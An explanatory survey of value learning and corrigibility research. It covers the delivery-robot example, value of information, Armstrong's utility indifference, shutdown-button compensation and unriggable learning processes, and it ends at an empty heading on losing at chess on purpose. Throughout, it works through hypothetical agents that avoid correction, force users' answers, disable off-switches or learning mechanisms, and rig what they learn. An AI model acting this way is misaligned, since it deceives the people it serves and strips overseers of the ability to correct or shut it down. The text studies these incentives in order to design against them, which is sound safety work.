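# Separating the gathering of evidence about human preferences from the agent that acts on it

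## Why an agent that learns our preferences may avoid us or steer us

Value learning is the area of AI safety research that studies machines that infer what people want from what they say and do, and then act on the result. The usual reason for building them, which Soares (2015) gives in *The Value Learning Problem*, is that human goals have so many dimensions that writing them down correctly by hand is "difficult if not impossible". A machine that infers goals can also take corrections as it goes along.

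Having one system both learn our preferences and act on them creates a problem. A user's answer can raise or lower the score the system expects to get, and a capable planner takes this into account when choosing its actions. Depending on how the designers set up the score, the system may do better by avoiding the user, pressing them towards a convenient answer, or pestering them for answers.

One family of remedies, going back to 2010, splits the system in two. A *gathering module* collects evidence about what people want and passes on an estimate. A separate *acting agent* chooses actions in the world. Its objective gives it nothing to gain from changing that evidence or, in the strictest designs, from receiving it.

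### Agents, reward functions and learning processes

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines the terms as follows. An agent alternates between taking actions and receiving observations, and the record of both is its history. A policy gives the probability of each possible next action, given the history so far. The environment gives the probability of each possible next observation in the same way. A reward function assigns a number to every complete history, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward.

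In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designers write the reward function. In value learning, a learning process uses a history h to assign a probability P(R | h) to each of several candidate reward functions R. The history contains the agent's actions as well as its observations, so the agent's behaviour can affect which reward function it ends up with. Every difficulty below arises from this influence.

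Designers could close it by keeping the two activities apart in time: an expert demonstrates, the machine learns, and only then does the machine act. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, explains in "IRL and VOI", a note on Arbital, why that is often too restrictive. People would like a machine to ask when it is uncertain and to tell them what it has and has not understood, and a machine that does this is learning and acting at once. ("IRL" is inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of a reward function from someone's behaviour. "VOI" is value of information.)

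### The delivery robot

Christiano's example in the Arbital note is a robot that must deliver an item from a store. Based on past observations, the robot assigns 60% probability to the user wanting the item at home and 40% to the office. It gets a reward of 1 for delivering to the right place and 0 for the wrong one. One route to the house passes the restaurant where the user is eating lunch. If the user sees the robot heading the wrong way, they can say so, and the robot will correctly infer where to deliver the item.

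Suppose the robot runs the simplest algorithm, which finds the reward function that best explains the evidence so far and then maximises it. Its current best guess is "home", so its current reward function gives a home delivery a score of 1 and an office delivery a score of 0. If the robot avoids the restaurant, it delivers to the house and scores 1. If it passes the restaurant, there is a 40% chance that the user says "office". The robot would then adopt a new reward function and go to the office, which scores 0 under the reward function it holds now. The expected score with feedback is therefore 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, which is 0.4 lower than without feedback. The robot would take any detour that lowered its score by less than 0.4 to stay out of the user's sight.

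The sign does not depend on the particular numbers. Call the present reward function R₀, the act it ranks highest a₀, and the act the robot will choose after answer e, under its revised reward function, aₑ. Then

gain from feedback = Σₑ P(e) · R₀(aₑ) − R₀(a₀).

No act scores higher than a₀ by R₀, so the gain is never positive. It is negative whenever some possible answer would move the robot to an act that R₀ scores lower. (This sets aside any other use the answer might have, such as news about traffic.)

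Hedging between the two guesses helps, but it still gives the robot no reason to seek feedback. Suppose the robot maximises the weighted sum of the candidates, 0.6 for home and 0.4 for office, with the weights frozen at their present values. Without feedback it goes home and scores 0.6. With feedback it expects 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, so feedback lowers its expected score by 0.08. At even odds, feedback makes no difference to the expected score. *Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post, describes this case with a drone carrying a sandwich to someone who may be at home or at work. The drone could find out which at a small loss of utility, but its present utility function rates the two places equally, so it has no reason to do so.

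Christiano also considers two cruder fixes. A robot that ignores feedback keeps driving to the house even when the user protests, and if the user might switch it off, it again has a reason to take the detour. A robot that fails to foresee changes in its own values can go round in circles without achieving anything, and it still does not seek out the user.

Now suppose the user, the route and the probabilities stay the same, but the robot judges its future deliveries by a different standard. It treats where the user wants the delivery as an unknown fact, like the location of a parking space, and scores 1 if the delivery matches that fact. It expects 0.6 if it goes to the house without feedback, and 1 if it gets feedback and goes wherever the user says. Feedback raises its expected score by 0.4, so the robot will go out of its way to pass the restaurant.

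### Why free information should never hurt

Decision theorists had a general account of the second robot long before anyone worried about the first. The value of information is the difference between the best expected score an agent can get by learning something before it decides, and the best it can get by deciding at once:

VOI = Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ Σₛ P(s | e) U(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) U(a, s).

Here e is a possible result of the observation, a is an available act, and s is a state of the world. U(a, s) is the utility of doing a in state s. For the second robot, the first term is 1 and the second term is 0.6.

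This quantity is never negative if making the observation does not itself make the agent worse off, and it is positive if some possible result would make another choice better than the agent's original one. This theorem is usually credited to the statistician I. J. Good, who published a short proof in 1967. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, traces it further back, to a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson and to notes that Frank Ramsey left unpublished.

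The proof is short. Since P(e) · P(s | e) is the joint probability of e and s, both terms add up the same quantities over the same results and states. In the first term the agent picks an act separately for each result, while in the second it must pick one act for all of them. An agent that picks separately can still pick the same act every time, so the first term cannot be smaller. *Don't Look Now* (Ahmed and Salow) compares this to tax policy. A government that can set the best regime for each US state separately secures at least as much net income for its citizens as one that must impose a single regime on the whole country.

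The guarantee holds only in expectation. In Pettigrew's example, the weather is equally likely to be sunny, windy or rainy. Staying indoors is worth 8, while going out is worth 14 if it is sunny, 6 if it is windy and 1 if it is rainy. Going out averages 7, so you stay in. If you then learn, correctly, that it is not raining, going out averages 10, so you go. If it turns out to be windy, you get 6, when without that information you would have stayed in and got 8. But on average, finding out whether it is raining raises the expected score from 8 to about 9.3.

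The first robot loses 0.4 from a free answer because it breaks the last of the theorem's three conditions. Wheeler lists them in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*: the agent is certain that it will choose the option with the highest expected utility, it revises its beliefs by standard conditional probability, and its preferences over outcomes stay the same throughout. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, illustrates a failure of the first condition with a "compulsive loser", who draws the right conclusion from an experiment and then picks the worst available act. The best-guess robot's reward function will change as soon as the user says "office". Judged by the reward function it holds now, the robot will then act much like the compulsive loser.

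Leonard Savage defended the principle, in a line Wheeler quotes, by saying that a person "is free to ignore the observation". The best-guess robot can't ignore it, because the observation changes the reward function it will use to choose. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* shows that an agent can be rationally required to turn down free and relevant information merely because it is uncertain how it will update, even if it isn't sure it will update badly.

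### When the agent can affect the answer

The theorem also requires that acts do not change the probabilities of the states, and this condition matters even more for value learning. Savage's theory assumes this act-state independence, which is why the formula uses the same probabilities, P(s), for every act. The proof also needs the observation itself to leave the relevant states unchanged. Skyrms gives an example from an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure that it is, which uses it up.

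Other people's reactions can also break the condition. Wheeler describes a two-player game in which both players are unsure which of two situations they are in, and each expects a payoff of 2. If the second player learns which situation it is, and the first player knows this, the second player's payoff falls to at most 1.5 because the first player now plays differently. A robot whose user adjusts to what the robot knows is in this kind of game.

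For the delivery robot, the condition fails when the designers define the right destination by what the user says. Stuart Armstrong proposed this variant to Christiano in an online exchange, *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning*. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an assistance game, in which a machine is rewarded by the human's own reward function without knowing what it is.) Armstrong adds an energy penalty for the trip to the office. Suppose this penalty is 0.1. If the robot asks and lets the user answer freely, its expected reward is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96. But the reward is "home is right if the human says 'home' when asked", so a robot that can force the user to say "home" raises the probability of that answer from 0.6 to 1, avoids the penalty by going home, and scores 1.

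Forcing the answer gains 0.04, and in general 0.4 times the extra cost of the office trip. This is a *manipulation incentive*, a gain the agent expects from changing people's preferences, beliefs or feedback as a means to its objective. The forced answer carries no information, since the robot knows beforehand what it will be, yet it is worth more than an informative one. Hosiasson proved a more general result than Good's, that a more informative observation is worth at least as much as a less informative one. Neither theorem applies here, because the robot's acts now change the probabilities of the states.

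Christiano replied that nobody should build the model this way. In the natural model, the user has some fixed preference, and the user's words are evidence of it. If the robot forces the user to say "home", the odds stay at 60 to 40, so forcing that answer lowers the robot's expected value from 0.96 to 0.6. On Christiano's account, manipulation appears only if designers write the update rules directly, without modeling where the observations come from, or if they make the user's preferences depend causally on the robot's actions.

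Armstrong answered that most proposals for value learning do one or the other, and that a Bayesian model can be badly wrong about people. For example, if a model assumes that humans are perfectly rational and always report truthfully, it implies that someone who says at gunpoint that they are maximally happy strongly likes being threatened.

The arithmetic confirms Christiano's point about fixed preferences. The point also relies heavily on the designer's model of how people's words depend on what they want, and Christiano conceded that such a model is very difficult to specify.

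### Receiving, changing and preventing evidence

An agent "wants" something here only in the sense that its expected score is higher if the thing happens. In that sense, the robots above want three different things.

The robot that treats the preference as a fact gains from receiving evidence about it. People usually welcome being asked, but the robot will also make someone worse off to get evidence worth +0.4 to it. If setting off visibly in the wrong direction is the surest way to make the user shout a correction, the robot gains by doing that.

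The robot whose reward depends on the user's spoken answer has an incentive to change that answer. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) follows earlier work in decision analysis in defining the value of control as the most a decision maker should pay a "hypothetical wizard" to set an uncertain variable as favourably as possible. A wizard who could make the user prefer home delivery would raise the fact-seeking robot's expected reward from 0.6 to 1 without a word being exchanged, so control over the preference is worth 0.4 to it. According to the paper, an agent has an incentive to control a variable only if it can actually influence that variable. A persuasive robot may be able to influence the user's preference.

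The forum post on the sandwich drone has a rougher test for the same thing, in which the machine is given a magic button that rewrites human brains. If pressing the button has positive expected utility for the machine, the design has a problem, even if the machine's only job is to sort pictures of handwritten digits.

The best-guess robot has an incentive to prevent evidence. In a more drastic case described by Soares, a system gives high ratings to outcomes full of animatronic figures that imitate happy people, and predicts that more training data would lower those ratings. It is able to remove its own learning mechanism, and may do so if it simply takes the highest-rated action. Soares doubts that protecting sections of the code would prevent this once a system can model and modify itself. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) works out conditions under which an agent's present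 values distort its learning of new ones, and gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem.

The standard definition of value of information covers only part of this. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines a variable as valuable to know if observing it raises the best expected utility the agent can reach, and applies this definition only to variables that the agent's decision does not affect. The definition therefore does not cover an answer the agent can alter. It also does not cover the −0.4, which arises because learning changes the goal.

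### Two remedies, and a third

In his Arbital note, Christiano offers two solutions, and considers both viable and at least one necessary. The first is to have the robot learn preferences about process as well as outcomes. The user would predictably say no if asked whether the robot should avoid the restaurant to escape correction, and the robot can learn this in the same way that it learns where parcels go. What it learns then works more like a set of robust instructions than like the user's ultimate values, since people have no fundamental interest in a robot's route planning. An agent that picks the actions its user would approve of works this way, and it will still ask questions when the user would think asking worthwhile. Christiano finds this approach somewhat ad hoc but easy to adapt to machines with limited memory and approximate reasoning.

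The second remedy gives the robot a fixed, indirect definition of what is valuable and lets only its factual beliefs change. It comes from Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*. Dewey's value learner considers every complete history h that might follow an action a, and weighs each candidate utility function U by the probability it would have at the end of that history:

value of a = Σₕ P(h | a) Σ_U P(U | h) · U(h).

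In the history where the robot asks, hears "office" and goes to the office, the office function ends up with probability 1 and the trip scores 1. Asking is therefore worth 1 and not asking is worth 0.6, so this robot behaves like the fact-seeking one. This result requires h to include *future* observations. As Christiano points out, if h includes only past observations, the formula reduces to the procedure that made the robot hide.

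Dewey's definition removes the gain from preventing evidence and keeps the gain from receiving it, but it removes the gain from changing evidence only if P(U | h) is well behaved. If P(U | h) takes the user's word at face value, the agent again gains by forcing the answer "home". The definition is also hard to use in practice. The forum post complains that value learners "do not play well with approximation". A version that looks only a fixed number of steps ahead has reason to tamper with its later selves, whose horizon will end later. The post suggests letting the agent predict future updates with a model, which need not be accurate, that leaves out the agent's influence on them. This is already close to separating the gathering of evidence from the agent that acts on it.

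Separation aims to make feedback worth 0 to the acting agent, rather than −0.4 or +0.4, and designs differ in how they do this and how fully they succeed. Compensation terms offset whatever the acting agent would lose or gain when a correction arrives. This removes its reasons to prevent or provoke the correction and, if the terms cover every possible answer, its reason to change what the user says. Uninfluenceable learning processes, whose result depends only on facts the agent cannot alter, remove the gain from changing the evidence. They also leave no reason to prevent the evidence from arriving, but the agent still gains by receiving it. The strictest designs remove the reasons to prevent, provoke or change feedback.

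Splitting the software into two programs is not enough. If the gathering module hands over its current estimate, and the acting agent maximises that estimate while expecting another to replace it, the system behaves like the best-guess robot and still avoids the restaurant. The acting agent's expected score must not depend on whether the next estimate arrives or what it contains. A delivery robot built that way drives past the restaurant if that is the shortest route, and the gathering module has to ask the question about home or office.

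## Cancelling the value of being corrected, 2010 to 2017

In *Utility indifference*, Stuart Armstrong (2010) of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposes a way to make an agent indifferent to being corrected. He imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, and a guard with a finger on a detonator who will destroy it at the first hint of trouble. A clever AI would neutralize the guard, the detonator or the explosives before doing anything suspicious. Armstrong would edit the AI's utility function so that it values an explosion exactly as much as no explosion. The AI then has no reason to disarm the explosives, since doing so would only complicate its plans. The designers must be able to read and edit the utility function, but they need not understand the rest of the AI.

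Convincing the AI that the detonator will never fire would have the same effect. *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a forum post from 2010, warns against this because the AI would then believe impossible things. An advanced AI might deduce that people had tampered with its beliefs, and why. It would still prefer the world without the explosion, so it might try to undo the change to its beliefs.

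### The compensation term

The 2010 construction uses a random event X with two outcomes, one of which, the trigger, almost certainly sets off the explosives. Armstrong groups together all possible worlds that share the same history up to X. Within each group, he changes the utility only of worlds with the trigger, subtracting their average utility and adding the average utility of the worlds without it. The two sets of worlds then have the same average utility, and Armstrong proves that the agent's decisions before X do not depend on the probability of the trigger.

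In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong extended this from destroying an agent to changing its values. A signal tells an agent that maximises u to maximise v from then on. When the switch happens, the agent's score becomes v + C, where

C = E[u | no signal] − E[v | signal].

Suppose the agent expects 10 under u if the signal never comes and 1 under v if it does, and let p be the probability of the signal. Without compensation its expected score is 10(1 − p) + 1p = 10 − 9p, so it loses 0.09 for every percentage point of p. With C = 10 − 1 = 9, its expected score is 10(1 − p) + (1 + 9)p = 10. In general:

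(1 − p) · E[u | no signal] + p · (E[v | signal] + E[u | no signal] − E[v | signal]) = E[u | no signal].

The two terms in v cancel. The two copies of E[u | no signal] have weights 1 − p and p, which add up to 1, so p drops out. If the agent expected 15 under v instead of 1, C would be −5, a penalty instead of a bonus.

Only the expectation of v cancels. Once the signal arrives, C is fixed, so the agent can improve its score only by doing well at v. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, prove this for a shutdown button, where u is the normal goal and v rewards shutting down safely. They also prove that until the agent sees the button pressed, it acts exactly like a u-maximiser that is certain nobody will press it.

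A fixed bonus for shutting down would not work. Soares and colleagues show that if the bonus is too low, the agent will spend resources to keep people away from the button. If it is too high, the agent will spend resources to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something harmful to alarm its programmers. A bonus that starts out right can also become too low, for example if the agent wins the lottery and so has more to lose from shutdown. The bonus therefore has to change with the agent's expectations.

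The choice of scale for measuring the loss also matters. Armstrong's forum post *Proper value learning through indifference* describes a donor who gives £10 a day to a malaria charity and thinks money given to Oxfam does a tenth as much good. To get the donor to switch to Oxfam, you can give £9 to the malaria charity yourself. The donor values £10 to Oxfam as much as £1 to the malaria charity, which makes up the original £10. This compensation is calculated entirely from the donor's old values, and the same method fails for a machine. If the new utility function were the old one minus 10, the machine would behave identically before and after, so the compensation would be zero, but its score would fall by 10 and it would resist the change. If the new function were the old one plus 10, the machine would sacrifice up to 10 to bring the change about. Subtracting the expected value of the new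 function, measured on that function's own scale, removes both problems.

### Causing, preventing and foreseeing the signal

The first case is prevention. Suppose the signal has an even chance of coming, and the agent can reduce that chance to one in ten by cutting the wire, which lowers u by 0.1. Without compensation, cutting the wire raises the agent's expected score from 5.5 to 0.9 × 9.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.01. With compensation, its expected score is 10 if it leaves the wire alone and 9.9 if it cuts it, so it leaves the wire alone.

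The same algebra removes the incentive for an agent that expects 15 under v to goad someone into sending the signal, because the deduction of 5 cancels the gain. Armstrong also proves that the agent is indifferent to which of two new utility functions it ends up with, as long as the choice makes no difference to u. The agent gains nothing by making v easier to satisfy in advance, because anything that raises the expected value of v raises the deduction by the same amount.

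Foreseeing the signal doesn't change the agent's behaviour either, even when this means losing u. Suppose the agent can collect 5 units of u now or 8 later, and it knows that it will have switched to v before the later chance comes. It waits, because E[u | no signal] includes the 8 units it would have collected as a u-maximiser. Then it switches and collects neither. Armstrong wanted an agent that doesn't plan around the transition, and this agent doesn't, but it forgoes 5 units of u as a result.

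The guarantee about causing the signal has a gap. Soares and colleagues give an example with a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses its own shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. E[u | no signal] is then 10, and the compensation makes the pressed case worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm. The probability of the signal no longer affects the agent's calculations, but the agent can still gain by choosing the circumstances in which the signal comes. Soares and colleagues compare this to what the philosopher David Lewis called "an irrational policy of managing the news".

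Armstrong's own version has a device that blocks this. The signal passes through a random process that nearly always lets it through but has a tiny chance of stopping it for good. The compensation then compares two cases in which somebody has pressed the button. *Indifference utility functions* writes the whole construction as one utility function:

U = (1 − I) · u + I · (v + C), with C = E[u | pressed, blocked] − E[v | pressed, switched].

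Here I is 1 if somebody presses the button and the switch goes through, and 0 otherwise.

An exchange under another forum post, *Double indifference is better indifference*, shows the difference. An agent builds a helper that will receive between 1 and 10 units of material, each enough for one paperclip. The helper can press a button that changes the agent's goal from paperclips to staples, and it can always make 42 staples. If it never presses the button, it makes 5.5 paperclips on average. A commenter suggested that the helper press the button whenever it gets 5 units or fewer. It would then leave the button unpressed only when it had 6 to 10 units, or 8 on average. Compensation based on that average would make the pressed cases worth 8 too, so the agent would expect 8 overall. Armstrong replied that the compensation should be based on cases where the helper presses the button but the goal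 doesn't change. In those cases the helper has 1 to 5 units, or 3 on average, so the expected score is ½ × 8 + ½ × 3 = 5.5, the same as if it never pressed the button.

This works only if the agent can't influence the blocking event, so the 2010 report recommends something like a quantum measurement. The event must also stay uncertain, because if the agent worked out that a block was impossible, the formula would involve dividing zero by zero.

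Even then, the agent acts as if something will always block the signal. Armstrong concedes that it will take bets at any odds against ever becoming a v-maximiser. It would treat a bet that wins a penny if the signal is blocked, and loses everything it owns if not, as a certain gain of a penny. One critic, commenting on *Proper value learning through indifference*, argued that the method therefore amounts to giving the AI a wildly false belief and is open to all the same objections. Armstrong answered that the agent's beliefs are correct, but that it can't gain by using one of them. That is true, and it may matter for an AI that examines its own beliefs, but the agent would still accept the same bad bets.

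The compensation also depends on the agent's own estimates, and *Double indifference* points out that the agent can gain by corrupting them. If it rewrites its estimator to give E[u | no signal] as 20 instead of 10, the compensation rises from 9 to 19. This incentive is limited because the agent will need the same estimator to make later decisions. Armstrong's remedy is a second layer of compensation for changes to the estimator. The second layer isn't needed if each estimator's expected value for a later estimator's answer equals its own answer.

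### Three aims and five methods

By 2017 there were several constructions of this kind. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, sorted them by purpose. The first is event-dependent rewards, where the agent's reward depends on some event but the agent has no motive to change the event's probability. The second is effective disbelief, where the agent behaves as if an event could never happen. The third is seamless transition, where the agent moves from one reward function to another as if it had not anticipated the change.

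They represent an event by an indicator, the probability that the event happened in a given complete history. An event is "unriggable" if, after any history, the expected value of its indicator is the same whatever policy the agent follows.

Their running example is a robot at a concert venue. It is supposed to give wristbands at the door to people old enough to drink, and later it serves drinks at the bar. Half the people are old enough, and the robot can judge this correctly by looks two times in three. It loses 1 if it asks for ID, and loses 1 if a human check, which happens 1% of the time, finds a mistake. At the bar it gains 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without. The robot gives everyone a wristband, because its expected reward is then 0.99 per person, compared with about 0.50 if it judges by looks.

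| Method | How designers build the reward | The robot's version |
|---|---|---|
| Compound reward | Add up several rewards, each multiplied by the indicator of an unriggable event | Not directly usable, since the robot decides who gets a wristband |
| Policy counterfactual | Replace the event with "it would have happened if the agent had followed a default policy" | Would this person have a wristband if the robot always checked ID? |
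| Causal counterfactual | Replace the event with unriggable events that the agent can't tell apart from it | Has a human checked this person and found valid ID, or found none? |
| Effective disbelief | Pay a constant whenever an unriggable event happens | Pay a constant whenever no human checks |
| Corrective reward | At the switch, add the best expected value under the old reward and subtract the expected value under the new one | Reward wristbands first and drinks afterwards, with a correction in between |

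The last four methods all stop the robot from handing a wristband to everyone, but they differ in how much control people keep. The policy counterfactual, which later work developed into a learning method, ties the reward to what would have happened under the default policy, so it doesn't suit people who want their actual decision to steer the agent. The causal counterfactual is meant for that case.

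A theorem about effective disbelief shows that the critic in the dispute over false beliefs was right about the agent's behaviour. The agent gets a constant reward if the event happens, which adds the same amount to the value of every policy because no policy can change the event's probability. The ranking of policies therefore depends only on the worlds where the event doesn't happen, exactly as it would for an agent that believed the event impossible.

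Corrective rewards also explain why some simple learning programs can be interrupted safely without one. *Indifference and compensatory rewards* gives the general corrective reward as V(R₀ | π₀) − V(R₁ | π₁), the agent's own valuation of its old reward and policy minus its valuation of the new ones. Interrupting the agent changes its policy but not its reward. A Q-learner, a standard type of reinforcement learner, values each state by the best state it could reach next, whatever it actually does, so both valuations are equal and the corrective reward is zero. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, a survey of these proposals, contrasts Q-learning with Sarsa, a related algorithm that learns from the rewards it actually receives and so may learn to avoid interruptions, though a small change fixes this. The survey argues that this result is unlikely to carry over to more capable systems, because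 Q-learning is safe to interrupt due to its inability to represent the possibility of an interruption, and a machine that understands off switches doesn't have that limitation.

### Ignoring effects through one channel

The researchers Jessica Taylor and Chris Olah tried to remove the incentive without compensating the agent. They wanted an agent to maximise some quantity while ignoring any effect its actions have through a particular channel. For example, it might maximise its reward while ignoring its effects on the program that calculates the reward.

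Let A be the action, B the state of the channel and O the outcome. The formula uses the agent's actual way of choosing actions, a probability distribution d, to generate the channel, and a rival distribution d′ to generate everything else:

score of d′ against d = E[U(O)], where A ~ d, B ~ P(B | do(A)), A′ ~ d′, O ~ P(O | do(A′), do(B)).

The notation do(·), from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means setting a variable from outside instead of observing it. The agent must use a distribution d that no alternative d′ scores higher than. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that one exists, though it may have to be a random mixture. Suppose the agent writes 0 or 1, an opponent sees the digit and copies it, and the agent scores 1 only if the two digits differ. Under the formula, the agent treats the opponent's digit as given. If the agent mostly wrote 0, the opponent's digit would mostly be 0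 and writing 1 would look better, so the only stable choice is to write each digit half the time. The formula gives this choice a score of 0.5, although the agent always scores 0 in reality.

In *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, Armstrong suggests something simpler: treat B as independent of the action altogether. The agent picks the action a that maximises

Σ_b P(b) · E[U(O) | b, a],

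where P(b) comes from some fixed background distribution over actions. Commenters found three problems. If the background distribution is random fumbling, nobody would ever press the button in response to it, so the agent is confident that nobody will and doesn't bother to look at it. The agent may also want to rewrite itself so that its early estimate of P(b) never changes. And it can enter a lottery and arrange to press the button if it loses. P(b) stays the same, but whenever the button is unpressed the agent has won.

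The Arbital survey gives an example of the same exploit. An agent treats the chance that a button will be pressed as fixed at 25%, and an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth. The agent commits to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits, and then calculates as if the chance of a hit had fallen to 25%.

Taylor and Olah's use of do(·) is meant to stop this. If the formula sets the button from outside, the button's state gives no information about lotteries or asteroids, and the agent gains nothing by linking them. But the agent then also ignores real evidence about whether the button will be pressed. In a commenter's example, an agent sees a coin land and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Somebody then presses a button if and only if the coin landed heads. Suppose a paperclip is worth 2 if the button is pressed, a staple is worth 1 if it isn't, and anything else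 is worth 0. The sensible policy is to make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails, which earns 1.5 on average. The formula treats the button as unrelated to the coin, so it scores that policy at only 0.75. It scores "always make paperclips" at 1, so the agent makes paperclips every time.

Another commenter thought this was the right behaviour, because the coin matters only through the button and the agent is supposed to ignore that channel. The reply was that people also want an agent that sees its operators getting worried to infer that its goal may be wrong and start limiting the damage, without trying to influence their decision. Conditioning on the button allows both this inference and the lottery trick. Setting the button from outside, which later work with causal diagrams describes as cutting a path, removes both.

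### Why an indifferent agent lets the button break

The main drawback of indifference is that an agent with no incentive to block correction also has no incentive to keep correction possible. Armstrong acknowledged in 2015 that an indifferent AI has no motive to protect its off button and may dismantle it for raw materials.

Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will choose an action that is better by u over one that is better by v if the button is pressed, however small the gain under u and however large the loss under v. Their example is an agent that writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. It will not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines stop when someone presses the shutdown button.

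In the earlier example, suppose that leaving out the stop command raises the expected value of u from 10 to 10.001 and lowers the expected value of v after a press from 1 to −1,000. The compensation rises from 9 to 1,010.001, so the pressed case is now worth −1,000 + 1,010.001 = 10.001. The agent therefore gains 0.001 by leaving out the command, whether or not anyone presses the button. The Arbital survey attributes the problem to the minus sign in front of v and gives the rule "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function".

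This is hard to repair because the designers wanted an agent that acts exactly like a u-maximiser until the signal comes, and a u-maximiser would take the extra 0.001. Any fix must make the agent give up some u to keep its shutdown behaviour, and someone has to decide how much. Soares and colleagues warn that "at all costs" is a bad answer, since the agent might spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

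Armstrong and O'Rourke note that the compensation is just as unprotected, because an agent could delete the corrective reward without gaining or losing anything in expectation. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full expected value of the new reward, which gives the agent a small incentive to keep the corrective reward.

Commenters on *Proper value learning through indifference* also worried about sabotage. Armstrong replied that the agent is compensated only for changes made through the approved route and will resist any others. This protects against an intruder who overwrites the agent's memory, but not against someone who feeds false information through the approved route, because the agent has no reason to check what arrives there.

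*Learning values versus indifference* compares the indifferent agent with one that is uncertain about its values and learns them by asking. The delivery robot that takes the user's word as the truth is an agent of the second kind. It expected 0.6 without asking, 0.96 if it asked, and 1 if it forced the answer. The gain of 0.36 from asking gives it a reason to keep the question-and-answer process working, and the further gain of 0.04 from forcing the answer gives it a reason to corrupt that process. An indifferent agent gets compensation for any change in its goal, so both gains are 0. Armstrong considered using compensation to make the two answers equally valuable to the agent while keeping the benefit of asking, but couldn't get the idea to work.

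In *Proper value learning through indifference*, Armstrong recommends keeping the agent indifferent and putting any desire for better values into a separate module that people could adjust. He thinks it dangerous to build an AI with a strong desire to improve its own values, because nobody knows how it would try to improve them. However, the acting agent would not give up any utility u to keep the module running.

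## When an agent can choose what it learns, 2016 to 2021

An indifferent agent gains nothing by interfering with its own correction, but it also gains nothing by learning. From 2016, Armstrong worked on an agent that still benefits from learning what people want but can't steer what it learns. He developed the idea in a series of forum posts, and he and his colleagues published the full definitions and proofs in 2020.

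### Scoring an agent by the goal it ends up with

A learning process is defined as any rule that turns a complete history h into probabilities P(R | h) over reward functions. This definition is broad enough to include a machine that writes down a reward function of its own choosing and then reads it back.

As in Dewey's formula, the value of a policy π is the reward the agent can expect under whatever reward function it has at the end. An agent can raise this value by getting better results under its final reward function, or by making sure that function is easy to satisfy. Armstrong and colleagues define two conditions that limit how far it can do the second.

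A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on the environment. Let μ be one complete hypothesis about how the environment responds to actions. There must then be a fixed rule η that gives each reward function a probability in each environment, such that

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h).

The agent's beliefs about its goal then depend only on η and its beliefs about the world. Its history gives it evidence about μ, but its actions cannot change μ.

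The weaker condition, *unriggable*, concerns averages. Take the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities at the end of a history, and average again over all the histories a policy might produce. The process is unriggable if, from any point onwards, the result is the same for every policy. In symbols, with h₀ for the history so far,

Σₕ P(h | h₀, π) Σ_R P(R | h) · R

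must not depend on π.

The agent's estimate of its reward function is then a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. A gambler's money at a fair table is a martingale because the gambler may win or lose a round, but no choice of bets changes the expected total. Likewise, an agent with an unriggable process may become certain that the user wants home delivery, but it can't choose actions that make this conclusion more likely on average. If it could foresee its estimate moving towards "home", it should have moved the estimate already. Ordinary Bayesian updating about facts works like this, so every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. The delivery robot's process was riggable because the robot could force its user to say "home".

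### The child who asks a parent

The main example in the 2020 paper is a child choosing between two careers. The child asks one parent, who says "banker" or "doctor", and treats the answer as final. Banking is easier to succeed at, so a child who ends up with the banker reward function gets 10, and one with the doctor reward function gets 1. The paper varies only the child's beliefs about the parents and keeps the learning rule the same.

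| What the child believes | Expected reward from asking the mother | Expected reward from asking the father | The learning process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| The parents answer independently, and either answer is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

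If the parents agree, the child has a fact to discover. The rule η picks banker in the world where both would say "banker" and doctor in the world where both would say "doctor". Asking either parent only reveals which world the child is in.

If the parents answer independently, each career is still equally likely whichever parent the child asks, so the child can't influence the odds. But no rule η reproduces what the child learns. In one world, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child asks the mother, it becomes certain of banking, even though it can't tell this world from the one where both parents would say "banker". So η must pick banker in both worlds. If the child asks the father, the same reasoning shows that η must pick doctor in the world where the parents disagree, but η can't pick both careers for the same world.

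In that world the choice of parent settles the career, and only the child's ignorance of its parents' preferences stops it from exploiting this. *Reward function learning*, a 2018 forum post, points out that extra knowledge can therefore make an unriggable process riggable. If the child overhears that its mother favours banking, asking her becomes worth 10, while asking its father is still worth 5.5. In the family where the parents agree, overhearing the mother would also tell the child what its father thinks, so it would still gain nothing by choosing between them.

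Armstrong and colleagues say that a child who knows its parents disagree about its career isn't learning when it asks one of them, because it chooses the career by choosing which parent to ask.

### Losing at chess on purpose

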